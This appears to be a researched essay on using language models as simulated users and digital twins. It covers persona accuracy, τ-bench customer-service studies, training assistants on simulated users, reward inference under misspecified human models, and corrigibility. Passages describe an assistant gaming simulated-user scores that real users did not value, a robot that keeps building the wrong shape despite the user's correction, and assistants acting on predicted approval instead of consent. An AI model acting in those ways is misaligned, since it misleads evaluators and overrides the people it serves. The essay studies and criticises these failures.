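A ratio of 1 is the right target for a simulated population, but not for a best guess about one person. Suppose the predictions have the right average, their standard deviation is k times that of people's answers, and they correlate with those answers at r. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, the mean squared error is

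σ²·(1 + k² − 2kr)

With r = 0.2, predictions that vary as much as people do (k = 1) have an error of 1.6σ². Predicting the average for everybody (k = 0) has an error of σ², and the best choice, k = 0.2, has an error of 0.96σ². When a twin has little information about someone, its predictions should therefore stay close to the average. Making them more varied without better information only adds errors.

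An assistant can avoid this trade-off by predicting a probability distribution for each user instead of a single answer. If it knows little about the traveller, the distribution should be nearly as wide as the one for all travellers.

### What a demographic label adds

Developers often have only a few labels for a user, such as her age, gender or a disability. A language model told to answer as a member of a group may describe how outsiders see that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, attribute this to the fact that text on the internet rarely states its author's identity. Text that mentions an identity may well be written by someone who doesn't share it. The words "a blind person" in a prompt therefore point the model towards text about blind people, most of it perhaps written by sighted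 people.

A study with 3,200 participants and 16 identities tested whether language models told to adopt an identity answer more like people who have it or like outsiders imitating them. On questions about what it is like to have a certain identity, the study compared four models' answers with those of both groups using six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of these comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border properly.

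The models date from 2023. The six measures overlap, so the 24 comparisons are not independent. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge something like whether a phrase was offensive, because adopting an identity then made little difference to anyone's answers. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to the group's own, probably because authors' names do appear next to what they write.

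Wang and colleagues also found that models flatten groups, giving answers that vary too little among people with the same identity. They blame the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the usual penalty should preserve a minority of 40 per cent, as in the example of direct and indirect flights. The later training that turns a model into an assistant is a more likely cause, and all four models had it. Making the models' word choice more random increased the variety of answers but did not fully solve the problem.

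Simulating people from demographic labels can also make their opinions fit together too neatly. In the interview study, the average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic labels and 0.38 in those that used surveys and interviews. An assistant that knows only how the traveller votes would be too confident about her other views.

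Kang tries to avoid stereotypes by having a base model invent life stories in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". A program matches each story to a real survey respondent with similar demographic traits, and the model then answers the survey as a continuation of the story. Kang reports that this method reproduces the distribution of opinions in American surveys better than other ways of describing a person, including for under-represented groups. But an invented story shares only demographic traits with the traveller, so it can help a model represent the variety among people like her but doesn't show which of them she resembles.

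### The case for simulating groups

Many researchers who defend simulation want to know which of two messages works better on average, or whether an experiment is worth running, and do not claim to predict individuals. In a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a contributor who signs as Jessica cites evidence that simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones, even for studies that could not have been in the training text. Jessica recommends simulation mainly for piloting studies and exploring ideas, and warns that results become less reliable for particular groups and new situations.

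*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* supports both the defence and the warning. Across its nine experiments on business decisions, the models mostly reproduced the direction and statistical significance of effects, such as auction sellers setting a higher minimum price when there were more bidders. But the distribution of the models' answers often differed from people's, because they missed the spread, extremes and multiple clusters in people's decisions. Adjusting the randomness of the models' output reduced these differences, while chain of thought helped in some experiments and hurt in others.

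Even averages can be unreliable. In the 19 twin studies, the twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from people's. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Adding more twins would not help much, because they share the same bias. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four polling experiments from 2026. The twins came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by up to 12.8 points on questions that pollsters ask less often. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, but Pew Research Center also says that AI estimates understate disagreement and stereotype groups.

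The defence does not cover an assistant that acts for one person. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but each user is still affected by the error about her. Suppose half of all travellers like to reach the airport three hours before a flight and the other half one hour before. A model that predicts two hours for everybody gets the average right but is an hour off for every traveller. A company testing two messages can accept that the better one annoys some customers, but an assistant has only one user to satisfy.

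Predictions about groups are still a useful starting point for an assistant if they preserve the differences between people. Suppose travellers book the kind of seat they prefer 90 per cent of the time. If an assistant starts with a 60 per cent probability that a traveller prefers the aisle, and she then books a window seat, Bayes' rule gives an 86 per cent probability that she prefers the window. If the assistant instead starts at 95 per cent for the aisle because its model understates how much travellers differ, the same booking leaves a 68 per cent probability that she prefers the aisle, and the assistant will probably get her next seat wrong too.

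## Simulated users compared with real users

A developer can check predictions about one traveller against her bookings, but somebody has to talk to an assistant to test how it handles a whole conversation. Recruiting people for every new version is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Two studies from 2026 repeated such a test with real people instead of simulated users.

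### How a simulated customer works

Both studies used *τ-bench*, a test built by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024). It has 115 tasks for an online shop's customer-service agent and 50 for an airline's. The agent is a language model with a policy document and tools, small programs that look up or change records in a database. A second language model plays the customer. It receives written instructions that the agent cannot see, and it answers the agent's messages until it ends the conversation.

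One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. According to her instructions, she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should return the bottle. At the end, a program checks that the database shows this return and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

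Automatic scoring works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task at least 40 times and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. As a result, the simulated customer knows from the start what she wants and what she would accept instead, unlike many real customers.

A conversation about a shop task cost about 61 cents with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 simulating the customer. Developers can also rerun the same simulated customer any number of times, with no memory of earlier runs, to measure how consistent an agent is. GPT-4o completed 61.2 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was a little under 25 per cent.

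Simulated users also let developers train an assistant by trial and error before it interacts with anyone it could harm. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training helps real people.

Yao and colleagues noticed that their simulated customers sometimes made mistakes, such as accepting a lamp without checking its features. They argued that real customers vary in skill too, and that an agent has to cope with all of them. But a test measures an agent's success rate accurately only if simulated customers cause about as much difficulty as real ones.

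### Scoring 31 simulated users

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the same customers and scored each model on a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six parts.

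Four parts compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how she asks for or expresses uncertainty about things, and how she reacts to errors. Each part averages several measures, such as the share of messages with polite words. If a measure is M for the simulated user and H for people, its score is

100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

People were polite in 15.3 per cent of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0 per cent, so GPT-4o scores 48 on politeness.

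The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, calculated the difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulated user. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks, and the score is 100 minus this error in percentage points. The sixth part compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent afterwards.

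The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of all 31 models, and two other models. The scores for people come from comparing one group of participants with another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
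| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

The index is a poor guide for a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest scores, mostly because it doesn't write like a customer, but it reproduced the agent's success rates as well as a second group of people did, with a calibration error of 8.1 points in both cases. DeepSeek-V3.1's error was 11.9 points. Since the error is 8.1 points even between two groups of people, much of a typical simulated user's error may be ordinary variation between samples.

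### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

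This example is typical. People wrote 29 per cent of their messages in three words or fewer, and GPT-4o wrote 1 per cent of its messages that briefly. Simulated customers also gave more details at the start, so the agent had less to find out. When something went wrong, people repeated themselves or complained, while simulated customers tended to apologise or suggest something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. (Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions by searching for words and phrases in all messages, including those that did not follow an error.)

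The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing customers than with people. An airline that tested its agent with simulated customers would be unprepared for a traveller who writes "need to change my flight" and answers one question at a time.

Simulated users also rated the agent more favourably than real users did. When asked whether the agent felt human ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 answered an average of 1.11 steps higher than people. It also rated the agent's overall performance higher, by 18 per cent of the scale, but was slightly less likely to consider the task complete.

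The database check did not match people's judgement either. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6 per cent successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33 per cent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have been wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record. But the check also counts a correct refusal as a full success, even though the customer doesn't get what they asked for. The success rates in both studies therefore measure whether the agent did what the test's designers wanted, which is only part of whether it helped the customer.

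### Newer models and trained user models

More capable models were not generally better at playing users. The index tended to rise with general ability, as measured by public votes on chatbots, only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The study doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, but its results give little reason to expect that newer models will close the gap without training for this purpose.

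Four models trained specifically to play users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best prompted models. UserLM-8B, which was trained on real people's messages to ChatGPT, sometimes forgot its role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent. Small size does not fully explain these scores, because HumanLike-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to write more like a person, scored 59.8, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5. The agent also succeeded less often with each of the four than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulated customer that gives the wrong order number, for example, is hard to help however realistic it sounds.

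Telling a model how people behave did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, while the share for people was 6 per cent. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

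These results affect the evidence from the coding study described earlier. The agent with a separate user model fixed far more faults than the agent alone, but GPT-5, which scored 72.4 on the index, simulated the developer. Real developers may be vaguer and less patient, which could make a user model either more valuable or harder to build.

### Dialect and age

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have seen the tasks during training. Whatever the reason, a developer who switched simulated customers could mistake the nine-point rise for an improvement in the agent.

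They then had people do 18 of the tasks, after removing names and personality traits from the instructions. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks. The American participants were either White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, or Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. The table compares the participants with GPT-4o as the simulated customer.

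| Customers | Agent's success rate | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated (GPT-4o) | 50.0% | – |
| All US participants | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
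| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among older people, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant.

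In the study, the agent performed an action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0 per cent of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2 per cent of those with speakers of Standard American English. Messages from both groups were about equally long and polite. The study doesn't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because the groups also differed in race and perhaps in other ways.

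The two studies seem to conflict on how much simulated users inflate an agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues found an increase of as much as 14 points, while Seshadri and colleagues found one of about 5. In the second study, however, the average success rate for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matched the simulated rate, but simulation overstated success by more than 10 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The choice of model to simulate the customer may also explain some of the difference between the studies. Seshadri and colleagues compared people only with GPT-4o, which had one of the lowest calibration errors of the 31 models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

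A company could therefore test its agent on simulated customers, confirm the result with a few people who speak Standard American English, and never learn that the agent fails other customers more often.

### Chance in the difficulty levels

Seshadri and colleagues also concluded that simulated customers make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate tasks look easier. At the hardest of their six difficulty levels, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. At the level where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people.

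Chance could produce part of this pattern. The researchers ran each task five times with simulated customers, sorted the tasks by the number of successes, and picked three from each level. A task that failed all five times may have done so partly by chance, and would then tend to succeed more often if rerun, whoever played the customer. Similarly, some tasks that succeeded all five times did so partly by chance and would tend to succeed less often. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

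The results of Yao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the tasks' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fitted to GPT-4o's average success rate of 61.2 per cent and its just under 25 per cent chance of completing a task eight times out of eight. GPT-4o would then succeed in about 14 per cent of new runs on tasks it had failed five times out of five, about 60 per cent on tasks it had completed three times out of five, and about 91 per cent on tasks it had completed all five times.

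Regression could therefore explain nearly half of the surprising success at the hardest level. It explains none of the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, though the choice of three unusually difficult tasks might explain some of that drop. Regression also doesn't explain why the agent did worse with people overall, because new runs with simulated customers would probably average about 53 per cent rather than 50.

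With only three tasks per level, even customers who behaved exactly like the simulated ones would produce a calibration error of about 10 points by this estimate. The error for speakers of Standard American English was close to that, at 11.7 points, so GPT-4o may have simulated them well. The error for speakers of African American Vernacular English was much higher, at 20.3 points. Since both groups had the same tasks and levels, regression can't account for the difference.

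The same problem affects an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues changed the prompt. When they told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, and they took this as a sign that the levels are sensitive to the prompt. But by the estimate above, about 11 tasks would have moved if they had run the old prompt again. They also gave the simulated customer a name and a city from each country, which lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. These changes are hard to interpret for the same reason.

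Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by basing each task's difficulty on its average success rate across all the simulated users.

### People playing a role

The human participants in both studies were also playing roles. They were paid volunteers who followed written instructions, and none of them owned the water bottle or needed the flight.

This matters because the human participants caused many of the failures themselves. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent and the customer alone in 40.0 per cent. With people, the figures were 24.5 and 62.2 per cent. A participant can fail a task about exchanging a skateboard by overlooking the instruction to choose the most expensive one, a mistake real customers can't make because they choose for themselves.

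Real customers could still be harder to serve than the participants, because they may not know what they want or may change their minds halfway through. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check how well participants had followed the instructions, and kept only the conversations that passed. This probably removed some careless work, but it may have removed some realistic confusion too. The comparison shows that simulated users differ from people playing the same part, but it is still unknown how much either differs from a customer with a real problem.

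### Shoppers, programmers and rankings

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had forty people use Amazon's Rufus, a shopping assistant already available to the public, to look for things such as a monitor or an outfit for a summer wedding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as a digital twin of each person, with that person's background, personality and shopping habits in its prompt.

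The twins agreed well with people about whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9, but only about 2 per cent of them chose the same product as the person they imitated, and their sequences of actions overlapped little with people's. The F1 score is less impressive than it sounds, because participants were told to put a suitable product in the basket if they found one. If 82 per cent did so, a program that always predicted a purchase would also have scored 0.9.

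Unlike GPT-5.1 in the customer-service study, the twins rated their own satisfaction more cautiously than people did. Simulated users' ratings are therefore not always too high, so a developer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

Simulated users can also be hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of sessions with coding agents, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They wrongly chose the simulated user in 46 per cent of 312 judgements, which is not significantly different from guessing. But a simulated user who seems real to an observer may still make the agent's job easier than a real user would.

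Simulated users may be more reliable for ranking agents than for measuring how well each one works. If simulation raises every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. *EIBench* (2026) ranked language models on how well they handled emotional conversations. The rankings from two simulated users correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by people who had talked to the models. However, each model that played the user gave itself a higher score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked several places lower with people. Neither customer-service study could test rankings, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

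### Training assistants on simulated users

Unrealistic simulated users can make a test misleading, but the test can be repeated with real people. An assistant trained on such users carries what it learned into its work. To measure the effect of this training, Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant with 3 billion parameters, each on conversations with a different simulated user. Two language models scored every conversation by how well the assistant had met the user's goal, which the assistant could not see.

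One simulated user was an ordinary model instructed to role-play. Another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, as UserLM-8B was. The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn. The table shows the model-assigned scores, converted to a 0–100 scale, and people's choices.

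| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The second assistant's score rose by 20 points when it was tested on the simulated user it had trained with, yet people liked it no better than the original. Its score rose by 12 points with the fine-tuned simulated user, which would have given a developer only a partial warning. One reason to distrust these scores is that the assistant had been trained to raise them. People preferred the third assistant to the second 57.3 per cent of the time.

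More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of tasks taken from real chats and scored by other language models, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing user beat the original assistant 55.4 per cent of the time. The win rate rose to 59.9 per cent when conversations opened with a real person's message, and to 61.3 per cent when the simulated user was given a personality, such as being impatient. It was 68.4 per cent after training with the fine-tuned user, and 75.0 per cent when the fine-tuned user was a larger model. Using a larger model for role-play made no significant difference.

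These results seem to conflict with the low scores of UserLM-8B and similar models on the User-Sim Index. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) helps to explain this by distinguishing whether a simulated user behaves consistently with real users from whether it is useful for a given purpose. The tasks also differed. A simulated shop customer has to keep track of order numbers and fallback options, which small fine-tuned models do badly. In the training study, the simulated user needed only a general goal, such as making a text more concise, and the fine-tuning data came from that kind of conversation. The advantage was largest for creative writing and role-play, with no significant difference for mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

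*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) went further and used the simulated user's own feedback as the reward. Assistants trained this way did better than those trained on scores from a separate model, and training took less computing power. Performance was again measured on WildBench, this time as the share of checklist items each response satisfied. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that people liked no better than the original had also improved on this measure, from 51.1 to 53.6 per cent, so a small gain on it may not matter to users.

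The evidence that realistic simulated users produce better assistants comes from one small assistant and three kinds of writing. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user must stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behaviour. They did not train assistants that use tools, such as one that changes a traveller's booking.

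## What an assistant does when its model of the user is wrong

A wrong prediction about a user causes harm only when an assistant acts on it. How much harm depends largely on the assistant's confidence, because an uncertain assistant can ask the user before acting.

### One flight and two levels of confidence

A traveller can fly at 6:00 or at 10:00, and the early flight is $60 cheaper. She books the early one. A month later she makes the same trip at the same fares, but this time her assistant does the booking. It assumes that the later time is equally likely to be worth $30 or $100 to her. She is better off on the early flight if the later time is worth $30, and on the later flight if it is worth $100.

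The assistant uses the Boltzmann formula and assumes that her β is 0.05 per dollar. She would then have picked the early flight with probability 0.82 if the later hour is worth $30 to her, and 0.12 if it is worth $100. Bayes' rule gives 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12), so the assistant is 87 per cent sure that the early flight is right for her. But if she chooses less carefully and her β is 0.01, the two probabilities are 0.57 and 0.40, and the assistant should be only 59 per cent sure.

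Let q be the cost of asking her and L the cost of a wrong booking. If the early flight is right with probability p, booking it costs (1 − p)·L on average. The assistant should therefore book without asking only if

p > 1 − q / L

Suppose the penalty is 1 for asking a question and 5 for making a wrong booking, so the threshold is 80 per cent. The table shows what happens for each combination of assumed and actual β.

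| β the assistant assumes | Her actual β | Assistant's confidence | What it does | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 87% | Books | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 87% | Books | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 59% | Asks | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 59% | Asks | 1.00 |

Assuming too high a β adds 1.06 to her costs, and assuming too low a β adds 0.36. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports the same asymmetry in simulations and recommends erring towards a low β. When a person chooses badly, a program with a high β treats her mistake as strong evidence of what she wants. A low β does less damage even when she never makes mistakes, because her true preferences still explain her choices as well as any others do. Language models tend to expect too much rationality from people, which corresponds to assuming too high a β,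 the more harmful error here.

The advice depends on questions having a low cost. If a question cost 2, overconfidence would add only 0.06 to her costs and underconfidence would add 1.36.

An assistant can also estimate β instead of assuming it. Ghosal and colleagues assigned preferences to simulated people, so that any bad choice was plainly a mistake, and fitted β to 20 of their responses. Programs using the fitted β learned the simulated people's preferences about as well as programs given the true value. When the simulated people were very unreliable, programs using the fitted β did much better than programs that assumed a β of 1. An assistant can't assign a traveller preferences for her own trip. It could ask her to pick flights for an imaginary colleague who values the later hour at $50, but she may choose less carefully than she would for herself.

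The assistant can also use her consistency to estimate β. In this example, two bookings by the same traveller at the same fares would match about 75 per cent of the time if her β were 0.05 and 52 per cent if it were 0.01. Until the assistant has seen enough bookings to tell which value is right, it can allow for both. If it considers them equally likely, it is 73 per cent sure about the early flight, so it asks her.

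### Errors that more data will not correct

A long record of choices solves part of the problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that inference with the Boltzmann formula tolerates any error in β. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behaviour.) *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the utilities, so a program whose β is five times too high will infer utilities five times too small and still rank the options correctly.

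However, this works only if the program can rescale everything, which it may be unable to do when prices are in dollars. Suppose the later hour is worth $100 to the traveller and her β is 0.01, so she takes the early flight 40 per cent of the time. An assistant that counts every dollar as one unit of utility and assumes a β of 0.05 will conclude from this that the later hour is worth only $68 to her. It still picks the right flight at a price difference of $60, but picks the wrong one at $80. More bookings at the old fares won't correct the error. The assistant needs bookings at several different fares so that it can also estimate how much she cares about money.

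Errors about how much a person discounts later payoffs, or about what her actions lead to, are worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard methods are not robust to even a tiny error of either kind. Suppose the traveller books the early flight because she believes there is a bus to the airport at four. If the assistant knows that the bus no longer runs, and assumes that she knows too, it will conclude that she doesn't mind paying for a taxi. The proofs are for the worst case, so they show that the inference goes badly wrong for some preferences, but not that ordinary preferences are among them. Assuming that people always choose the best option is riskier still. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that assumption tolerates no error at all, while the Boltzmann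 formula tolerates many kinds.

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she compared both packets concludes that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices. Similarly, if the traveller never scrolled down to the 10:00 flight, her booking is not evidence of her view of the later hour. The correct probability is then still 50 per cent, and the average loss from booking without asking is 2.5.

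Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds. The typical mistake did not change how well the robot performed, but a few made it perform much worse. The worst results came when the person's list of options and the robot's each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only on the robot's list. The person then chose the best of a poor selection, and the robot inferred that they had rejected something better. An assistant that draws up the list of flights can at least record which ones it showed her, but not which ones she read.

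### How accurate does a user model have to be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to whether a tiny error in a user model can ruin the inference. The question matters because improving the model would be pointless if a tiny error could always ruin the inference.

The pessimistic answer applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any record of behaviour, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose preferences the program gets badly wrong. This person departs from the model's predictions at the actions in the record and almost nowhere else. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

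The optimistic answer requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if caring more about something makes an action less likely, then caring about it even more must not make the action likely again. A traveller who values the later hour more, for example, should never become keener on the 6:00 flight. Under this condition,

average squared error in preferences ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D is the divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts she will act, averaged over the situations she meets. The constant c is larger when her choices depend more sharply on what she wants. Halving D halves the limit on the error, so a better user model helps. But the limit is loose for someone whose preferences are hard to infer from her choices.

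To test this on people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from their play. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players. As they moved the program's assumptions step by step from near-perfect play to this imitation, the error in the inferred position shrank. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number, and the final comparison used the imitation in place of the real players.

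*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. A traveller who books cheap flights may want to save money and be good at it. In principle, she may instead want to waste money and be extremely bad at it, or want nothing and book by habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings, so an assistant that could predict her every action still couldn't tell which was correct.

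When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for working out what a person wants. One of the simplest explanations is that she wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another, that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always fails to get it, is about as simple as the sensible one. An assistant therefore needs assumptions about people that don't come from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that humans seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody is being irrational.

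Fine-tuning a language model with records of behaviour can improve its predictions of what a person will do, but those records don't settle what she wants. This is an argument for using language models, because the text they learn from is full of people's judgements of each other. When GPT-4o inferred which sweets somebody liked, its answers closely matched other people's inferences.

### Training an assistant with the wrong builder

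The studies above measure errors in what a program infers. Laidlaw and colleagues used their Minecraft building game to measure how a wrong user model affects the help an assistant gives.

Researchers trained eight assistants to help build a house, each with a different model of the builder. Two of the models maximised reward, three imitated people, and three, called piKL models, combined imitation with planning. The researchers then tested each assistant with the other models for 100 games each, measuring how much of the house got built and how many blocks the builder had to place or break. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst.

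Training with a builder that always works quickly and almost never makes a mistake prepares an assistant poorly for helping one who hesitates and misplaces blocks. However, the comparison favours the models based on recordings. Six of the eight models came from the same recordings of five people, so an assistant trained with any of those six was tested mostly with similar builders.

Only one of the eight assistants was tested with real people, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking would hold for human users. That assistant, trained with a piKL builder, cut the simulated builder's work from 245 actions to 179. The 16 human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than alone. They rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

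Participants especially liked how the assistant responded to corrections. When they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant removed others like them. Correction may be the most practical protection against a wrong user model, but some assistants don't allow it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example with two possible block shapes. For shape A, the person's next block has to go at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. If it starts with a probability b for shape A and sees her place a block at the side, its new probability is

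2b / (1 + b)

The block at the side is twice as likely if the person wants A, because someone building B would place it there only half the time. But if b, the robot's initial probability that the person wants A, is 0.3, seeing the block there raises it only to 0.46, and the robot still builds B. A block on top would make the robot more confident in B. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, a person who wants A has no move that will stop it from building B.

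The proposed remedy is a robot that assumes the user knows it is watching. A user who wanted B would then place her block on top to be clear, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. Other researchers have objected that such a robot relies on users actually trying to communicate through their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that the robot at least responds more to what users do. The evidence so far is a proof and simulations of the block game. A traveller can also just say "no", but this works only if the assistant treats it as more than another piece of weak evidence.

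### Predicted approval is not consent

An assistant that is 95 per cent sure the traveller would agree to move her dinner may treat that prediction as permission. Even if its confidence is accurate, she would have refused one in 20 such decisions. The assistant's prediction of her approval may also be too high, as GPT-5.1's ratings of the customer-service agent were, although not all simulated users err in that direction.

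The main objection to predicting a person's consent instead of asking for it is moral, and it would apply even if the predictions were always right. Asking tells her what is about to happen and gives her the chance to refuse. If an assistant changes the time of her dinner without asking, she may be content with the new time and still resent that she wasn't asked.

The rule for acting can include this resentment as a cost u, which she bears whenever the assistant acts unasked, even if it chooses correctly. The assistant should then act only if

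p > 1 − (q − u) / L

With the numbers from the flight example and u = 0.5, the threshold rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If she minds not being asked at least as much as she minds the question, no level of confidence is high enough. But the assistant now also has to predict u, and it may get that wrong too.

An assistant can guard against a wrong model of the user by asking when it is unsure, but an overconfident assistant will not notice that it should ask. A fixed rule, such as always asking before writing to another person or spending more than $200, works even when the user model is wrong because it does not depend on the assistant's confidence.

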